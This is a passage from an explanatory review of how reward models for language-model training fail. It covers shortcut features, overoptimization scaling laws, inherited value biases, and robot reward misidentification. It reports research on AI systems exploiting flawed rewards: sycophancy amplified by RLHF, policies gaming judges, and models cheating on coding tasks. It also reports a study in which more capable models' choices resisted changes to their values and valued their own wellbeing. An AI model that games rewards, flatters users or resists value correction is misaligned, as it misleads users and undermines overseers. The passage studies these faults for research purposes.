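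Features identified in one of the six models also worked in the other five, which suggests that they come from the shared base model. But the six models' scores on the hard pairs ranged from 34% to 54% before the repair, so fine-tuning apparently determined how much each reward model relied on them.

For comparison, the team subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain text from every response's hidden states at each layer they edited. One model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy ones. The reward now favoured plain text. Fein's projection is gentler because it removes only as much of the direction as each response contains, and does so once, just before the head.

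### Training against shortcuts

Developers can also try to prevent the fault during training. Yang and colleagues split the hidden state and compute the reward from only one part. They tested this method on a shortcut they planted themselves, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data that also contained the phrase, an ordinary reward model scored 11.4 points lower than one trained on clean data, while theirs lost 1.7 points.

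If the phrase appeared independently in each response, about 64% of training pairs had it only in the preferred response, and about 4% had it only in the rejected response. The training data therefore contained conflict pairs, which may have allowed the method to separate the phrase from quality. Without a planted shortcut, the gains were smaller. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 83.0% to 85.6% for maths and from 59.7% to 62.3% for dialogue.

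In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the training loss according to how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt's meaning from the response. Padding and flattery fit almost any prompt, so they contribute little to the reconstruction. The adjustment raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a correct refusal can look off-topic, so the researchers had to switch the adjustment off when it conflicted strongly with the human label.

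Such methods may help larger models less. The reweighting method by Liu and colleagues added 2.6 points on RewardBench 2 for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only 0.1 for one with 8 billion.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a problem with correcting shortcuts one at a time. Shortcuts tend to correlate with one another and with quality. If developers remove the reward for one, a policy in training can still raise its score through the others.

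A penalty meant to shorten answers can also unintentionally strengthen a reward model's bias against hedging. Suppose the model scores a hedged answer 0.5 points lower than a direct one, and the hedge adds ten tokens. A length penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens lowers the hedged answer's score by another 0.8, widening the gap to 1.3. The policy then has more than twice the incentive to sound certain.

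The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model against the Skywork Llama reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but predicted less reliably whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Without a penalty, training didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

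The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the errors. The rise in confidence was small, and shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out the facts. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success.

The paper also proves, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another shortcut or removes something useful. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The proof constructs several starting policies for which every such score is identical, but the correction succeeds for some and fails for others. Success depends on which responses the policy writes after the correction, and a fixed test set may not contain them. RM-Bench and the headline accuracy on RewardBench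 2 both have this limitation.

An existing length correction failed in roughly this way. It cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of responses. But among responses to the same prompt, where a policy competes for reward, the four newer reward models from Fein's study ended up favouring shorter ones. When the corrected Allen model was used to pick the best of 64 maths solutions, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein's repair did better on this test, with average accuracy across the five models rising from 62.1% to 62.8%. On open-ended prompts, it improved the chosen responses for four models and worsened them for the Allen model.

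The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that the reward model had shifted to another shortcut. They recommend testing a correction on responses selected or written under the corrected reward, and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. This test covers only the features that testers choose to track.

### Do frontier reward models have the same faults?

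A supporter of the scale view could reply that these are faults of small models trained on public preference data. The five models in Fein's study have at most 8 billion parameters, and frontier laboratories can afford larger models and better labels.

The argument that larger reward models avoid these shortcuts is weak. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, was barely better than guessing on RM-Bench's hard pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined social biases in five reward models, one with 70 billion parameters, and reached the conclusion in its title.

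The point about data is stronger, since a better recipe removed most of the reliance on formatting without a change in model size. A lab with good data may well have dealt with the shortcuts it knows about. But better preference data would not remove every fault, because reward models also inherit some differences in values from their base models, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

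Outside researchers can't check the reward models behind current assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for shortcuts, because the companies have not released them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* is one of the few public accounts of a faulty reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal meant to identify good answers had accidentally given higher scores to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

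OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tested the model noticed the goblins immediately. The case shows that a leading laboratory trained a widely used model on a reward that favoured an irrelevant feature, and found the cause only after release. Tests for length, formatting or flattery would not have caught the fault. One case cannot establish how common such faults are in frontier rewards, or whether larger reward models have fewer.

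## Whether reward models built on different base models agree

If pretraining gives every large model the features people care about, and preference training then selects those features, reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree even if they started from different base models. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answer to any question. If two reward models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one of them doesn't match the people who supplied the comparisons, but models that agree may still share a mistake.

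### "Freedom" and "love"

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. That was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Two of the reward models had the same developer and the same preference data, but the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, while the one built on Gemma scored "love" highest.

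Base model alone explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. When the researchers also included developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position explained nearly all of it. But these factors overlap too much to separate their effects cleanly. For example, three of the four Gemma models were in the leaderboard's top five, and all six Llama models were between 10th and 20th.

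In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian's team tested the same ten reward models again, this time with 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The team scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of the full vocabulary. One dictionary supplied 263 words for "agency", which means pursuing individual goals (success, freedom), and "communion", which means forming relationships (love, family).

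When prompted for the best thing, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing, which suggests a difference in values and not just a tendency to rank certain words highly. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two families' average rankings were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the family with the higher average for a kind of word would be higher than a random ranking from the other family about 61% of the time.

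This difference is relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma models averaged 5 and 0.

The second dictionary, with 2,040 moral words, gave less clear results. Llama models favoured words about authority and fairness as answers to the positive prompts, and Gemma models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so the models may favour those words whatever the question.

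### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Public reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so the team examined the language models they were built on. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to 82 nouns, both in the pretrained models and in their instruction-tuned versions.

The team also described the difference between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a policy for straying from its starting model $\pi_1$. The best policy under that penalty is

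$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. Rearranging gives the reward that would turn one model into the other:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In practice, this ratio can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever write. The team therefore weighted it by the token's average probability, with $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's:

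$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Of more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" lowest, apart from a formatting mark. The team then compared seven Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, with three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. These are the scores against Llama 3.2 3B:

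| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

This counts against the idea that scale brings models together. However, the score also moves further from zero when a model gives more probability to an answer it already preferred. Suppose Llama gives "love" a probability of 10%. If Gemma gives it 50%, the score is −0.48, and if Gemma gives it 90%, the score is −1.10, although "love" is Gemma's first choice both times. The comparison also covers only two words and one prompt. It shows that larger models did not converge on this question, but not that their values moved further apart.

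### The same comparisons with different base models

For a controlled test, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. It saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question.

In training with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and the remaining gap stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. As the models moved towards each other, the Gemma model's score rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's score rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

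The team tried between 13,000 and 106,000 preference comparisons and found that it took about 100,000 to mitigate the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. The source of the comparisons mattered little. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma model did. Its gap with the Llama model did not narrow during training, and it still differed from both other models with the most data.

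Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developer used a method that preserves the model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. The researchers' own training runs used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, so they cannot show whether full fine-tuning of a much larger model would remove more of the inherited difference.

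Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in policies. They told a model how many stars a speaker would privately give a friend's cake and asked what the speaker would say. From the answers, they inferred how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two feedback data sets with two algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the Qwen models kept giving more weight to being informative with either data set. This independently supports a lasting effect of the base model, but it doesn't show that the effect is in the rewards, because a policy keeps some habits of its starting model even when the reward is the same.

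### People disagree too

People differ over how to balance independence against close relationships, so neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, and a reward model that leans towards agency has not necessarily learned a shortcut. The balance can also shift with the situation. In the human data that Murthy and colleagues used as a baseline, people weighed candour against kindness differently depending on whether the researchers had told them to be informative or kind.

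This is a good reply to the claim that one family must have the wrong values, but it does not explain why the reward models disagree. Both learned from the same annotators' choices. Where they differ, those choices were not enough to determine the preference, and the base model helped to determine it, just as the relative strength of two features can determine whether a reward model favours correctness or length when the comparisons fit both. A developer who picked Llama for its speed would also get its leaning towards agency, even though nobody had decided that users want it.

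One-word answers may exaggerate the problem. Preference data sets mostly compare full replies to ordinary requests, so a reward model gets little training in scoring single words, and its base model may influence those scores more than usual. The 54 prompts also vary little, because they all ask for the best or worst thing in slightly different words. However, Christian and colleagues found the same qualitative patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long.

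*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested how limiting answers to one word affected the responses of 105 language models. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 94% of the time with the limit and 95% without it. But when Parikh ranked the models by how distinctive their answers were, the rankings with and without the limit had a correlation of only 0.58. One-word answers may therefore be better evidence of what models have in common than of how two models differ.

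### Ensembles and shared errors

Disagreement between reward models can be useful, because averaging the scores of several models cancels some of their individual errors. Researchers call such a group an ensemble. If each of $K$ members has an error variance of $s^2$, and any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

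Averaging the scores of five reward models reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 68% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, adding more models cannot reduce it below 60%.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much reward models' errors overlap. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, again changing only the seed.

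For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But at every size, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Some of these disagreements were probably between responses with nearly equal rewards. Still, reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, so even chance differences in pretraining affect the reward.

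Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also worked better. The researchers used reward models with 3 billion parameters to pick the best of several summaries of a forum post. According to a larger reward model, the picks beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time for single models, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining seed and 90% for ensembles with different seeds.

However, policies trained on an ensemble's score still exploited errors that all five members shared, since averaging does not remove a mistake that every member makes. One policy wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Another policy's summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several later ensembles that save compute by attaching multiple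 heads or small add-on matrices to one shared base model, but these give up the diversity in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Some of this overlap could reflect mistakes in the answer key, because good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

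*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how such overlap hurts majority voting. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. These studies tested language models answering questions, not reward models, but developers also use language models as judges.

### Preferences that grow more alike with scale

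*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that values converge. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used the choices to estimate each outcome's utility (a number showing how strongly the model favours it). More capable models had more similar utilities. The researchers suggest that this is because their pretraining data overlaps, though similar fine-tuning could also contribute. In the open models whose training stages Parikh could compare, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) moved models further towards the one-word answers that most models give than any other stage did.

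Some of the resulting preferences are ones that few people would endorse. To compare human lives across countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The more capable a model was, the more its choices opposed changes to its values, though the less they favoured coercive power.

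The exact exchange rates depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with five models while varying the task, for example by asking the model to choose as part of writing a news article or a school essay. The broad ordering of outcomes held, but rankings within a category changed considerably, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

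That difference may also explain why Mazeika's team found convergence while the gap between Llama and Gemma grew. Two models can agree on the large differences among 500 outcomes and still disagree on the finer choices that reward models have to make.

How closely reward models agree with people depends on which people the researchers ask. Christian and colleagues found some agreement between reward models' rankings and 1.8 million comparisons from a website where volunteers rank people, things and ideas. Those volunteers are unlikely to represent the public, however. Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* found that reward models agree poorly with the opinions of several demographic groups.

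Reward models from both the Llama and Gemma families also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", as answers to the "greatest thing" question. Christian's team suspects that training meant to make models harmless caused this, because such words appear disproportionately often in the responses annotators reject. If so, the two families agree because they learned the same shortcut, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

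## What happens when a policy is optimized against the reward

A reward model that does well on a fixed test set can still fail once a policy trains against it, because training pushes the policy toward responses that the model overrates. As the policy writes more of these, optimization itself causes a distribution shift, moving the policy's output away from the reward model's training data.

Suppose a policy writes, on average once in 10,000 attempts, a bad response that the reward model scores above every good one. A test set of 2,000 responses has an 82% chance of containing no such response. But if a developer generates 10,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, it has a 63% chance of being one of these bad responses.

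### Measuring optimization effort

Best-of-$N$ selection samples $N$ responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Unlike reinforcement learning, it does not change the policy's weights.

Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

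$K$ is zero if the optimized policy $\pi$ is the same as $\pi_0$, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that $\pi_0$ rarely produces. For best-of-N, $K = \ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 for 100 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimized further against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

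The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both values depend on the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and falls to zero when $d$ is 5. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

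Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on proxy size. More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't.

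Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to features, such as answer length, that stop tracking quality outside the training data. Their reason is that if the proxy's errors were just normally distributed noise unrelated to quality, some optimization would be wasted on the noise, but true quality would keep rising. If they are right, the fall in $\beta$ is evidence that larger reward models depend less on such features.

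The experiment could only detect differences between the proxy and the gold model, though. Both used the GPT-3 architecture, and a shortcut they shared would not have lowered the gold score. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup excludes any mismatch between human labels and what people want, which is where label bias would appear.

### A revised law for preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that combines it with optimization effort:

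$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$\Delta$ is the gain in true reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt.

The first limit comes from the policy. The best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average. Since $K$ is close to $\ln N$, even a perfect reward model cannot raise quality by more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt. The comparisons can at most identify the best of those suitable responses.

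The lower limit applies, so raising $K$ much above $\ln(pM)$ gains a developer little and risks overoptimization. If every response suited the prompt, the ceiling would be 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons, 5.4 with a million and 6.5 with a billion.

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. A curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, even when noise had changed a third of the labels. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57% for the smallest proxy. A curve in $\ln M$ fitted that proxy about as well as the square root, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns.

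This is strong evidence against relying on more preference data alone. It is much less informative about pretraining, because the theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others. Under that assumption, a model that learns one answer is good learns nothing about similar answers, but a pretrained representation helps mainly by allowing such inferences. A better representation might raise the whole curve without changing its shape.

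The measured gains are also optimistic, because the team found the best value of $N$ by consulting the gold model, which a developer with only the proxy cannot do. They simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses and did not train a policy.

### Larger judges, and more accurate ones

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues trained policies on creative writing. They first built a gold judge with 32 billion parameters from votes on Reddit stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its choices as labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these named the better story immediately ("answer-only"), and others reasoned first ("thinking"). During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and the policy learned from that choice. The gold judge compared stories from different stages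 of training to give each stage an Elo rating.

A 4-billion-parameter policy reached peak ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719 when trained with answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the largest judge would win about 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the smallest. Increasing the judge's size therefore continued to improve the policy even when the judge was already the larger of the two.

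With thinking judges, scores followed judge size less consistently. The policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 1507 and the one trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 1451, a gap that corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. The two policies peaked at steps 460 and 440 of roughly 460, so longer training could have changed their order, and the reversal is only weak evidence that a larger judge can be worse.

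Test accuracy did not predict which judge would train the better policy, which is a more serious problem for the scale view. At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the gold labels more often than the answer-only judge, yet the answer-only judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a thinking judge saved partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a stronger policy than a later version at 82.3%.

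The ranking of the two kinds of judge may not reflect human taste. The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold judge was also answer-only, so it may have shared preferences with the judges it favoured. A different language model preferred the stories from answer-only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated stage of answer-only training opened with the same line. The gold judge still rated the policy from that stage highly, which suggests the policy may also have been exploiting the gold judge's weaknesses.

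### When people approve of the wrong behaviour

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

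The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

Offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the model because the users had responded well.

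That response suggests label bias more than a shortcut. Users approved of the new behaviour, at least at first, so the ratings themselves were a poor guide to what was good for them. If the reward had relied on a shortcut, people should have disliked the resulting responses, and fresh ratings would have exposed the fault. A larger model trained on the same ratings would have predicted users' approval more accurately. The cause is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the effect of each. The later reward for goblin metaphors looks more like a shortcut, since OpenAI describes no evidence that users wanted them.

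Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how optimization can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. In a simple case of their analysis, every response that agrees with a user's false belief scores $\delta$ points more than every response that corrects it. If $p$ is the starting policy's rate of agreement and $\eta$ is the strength of optimization, the new rate $p'$ satisfies

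$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\eta\delta}$$

Suppose labelers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives $\delta = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A policy that starts by agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time will agree 27% of the time when $\eta$ is 1, 65% when it is 5 and 94% when it is 10. The increase comes from bias in the labels, which the reward model in this example fits without error. Shapira and colleagues' main analysis likewise assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model of unlimited capacity.

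Another experiment tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the mistake. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimization can therefore also strengthen honesty if the reward favours it. The experiment does not show whether the reward models learned to favour agreement from biased labels or from a shortcut.

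Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards encourage more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because people tend to favour responses that match their beliefs. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, but it gives developers a reason to have other people rate some of the responses.

### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

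The same pressure can spread good behaviour well beyond the training examples. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote reward criteria for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations in 12 domains, each with its own criteria for a good response, and used them to replace 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data. A second model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

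The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, which covered deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points, though scores fell significantly on three evaluations. In a stricter test, the special conversations were only about health, and that model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks.

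To separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, a control experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. This produced no significant gains on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved seven of them.

These results suggest that optimization does not always exploit a reward's flaws. They also fit the view that pretraining supplies useful features, which the reward must then select. Training on health conversations is unlikely to have taught the model what cheating at code looks like, so it had probably already learned something general about honest behaviour. But the model's size and the right conversations were not enough to improve it, and developers also had to specify what to reward.

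Some of the improvement may come from caution, since the model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. It still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. The study did not test ordinary reward models, because each conversation came with its own written criteria. The researchers also did not continue optimizing until quality fell, so they did not find the point at which these rewards would fail.

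### Must the reward model keep pace with the policy?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters to test whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's mistakes faster. If it did, developers would have to enlarge the reward model whenever they enlarged the policy. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The results were similar with a tiny reward model and with one of 3 billion parameters.

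The creative-writing experiments gave mixed results on whether scale helps. The highest rating, 1736, went to a policy with 8 billion parameters trained with an answer-only judge half its size. With thinking judges of 4 billion parameters, however, larger policies started to decline sooner. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The larger policy still reached the higher peak, so the extra size helped if training stopped in time, but knowing when to stop requires a measure of quality other than the reward being optimized.

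Over this range, a reward model does not have to be as large as the policy, and it may need fresh data more than it needs extra size. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gain rises by $\beta d \ln k$ if developers divide training into $k$ rounds and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses before each one. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. New comparisons can correct a shortcut as soon as the policy begins to exploit it, but they would not have corrected GPT-4o if the new ratings came from the same pleased users. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots.

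The largest policy in these scaling experiments had 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned that their scaling laws might break down for policies that are. A policy that can work out how its reward model scores responses could search for errors in that model far more efficiently than best-of-N does. The curves don't show how much larger or better trained the reward model would then need to be.

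## Evidence from robot rewards learned from images and video

Robots allow a more direct test of learned rewards than chatbots do. In a simulator, researchers can compute the true reward from the exact position of every object, then check what a robot trained on a learned reward does. Human feedback is also scarce. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, needed about a day to collect 200 preference rankings for one task on a real robot. The features that matter, such as where a gripper touches a cup, seldom appear in the captions many vision models learn from. If pretraining removes the need for explicit alignment in robotics, it probably does so in easier settings too.

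### Accurate rewards, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used the true reward to generate 52,326 preferences for each task. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

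| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the spinning was far faster than any movement in that data. The spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4, so the problem was the learned reward rather than the policy search.

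The reaching model's inputs included distractor features, such as the arm's angular velocity, that didn't affect the true reward. Performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed them. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the model's shortcut there relied on a relevant feature. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

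More preference data helped much more in feeding than in reaching or scratching. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching and from zero to 1.3% in scratching. Larger networks brought steady gains only in feeding with the most data. In one comparison, a larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, where zero means equivalent rewards), but further from it on the states the trained robot visited (0.707 against 0.598).

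For scratching, the inputs contained all the low-level information needed to work out whether a scratch had occurred, yet performance improved drastically when the researchers added a ready-made "scratched" feature. This is good evidence for teaching features deliberately when a network starts without pretraining. We can infer little from it about pretraining itself, because the networks were tiny and received lists of measurements, not images.

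### Adapting a pretrained image encoder

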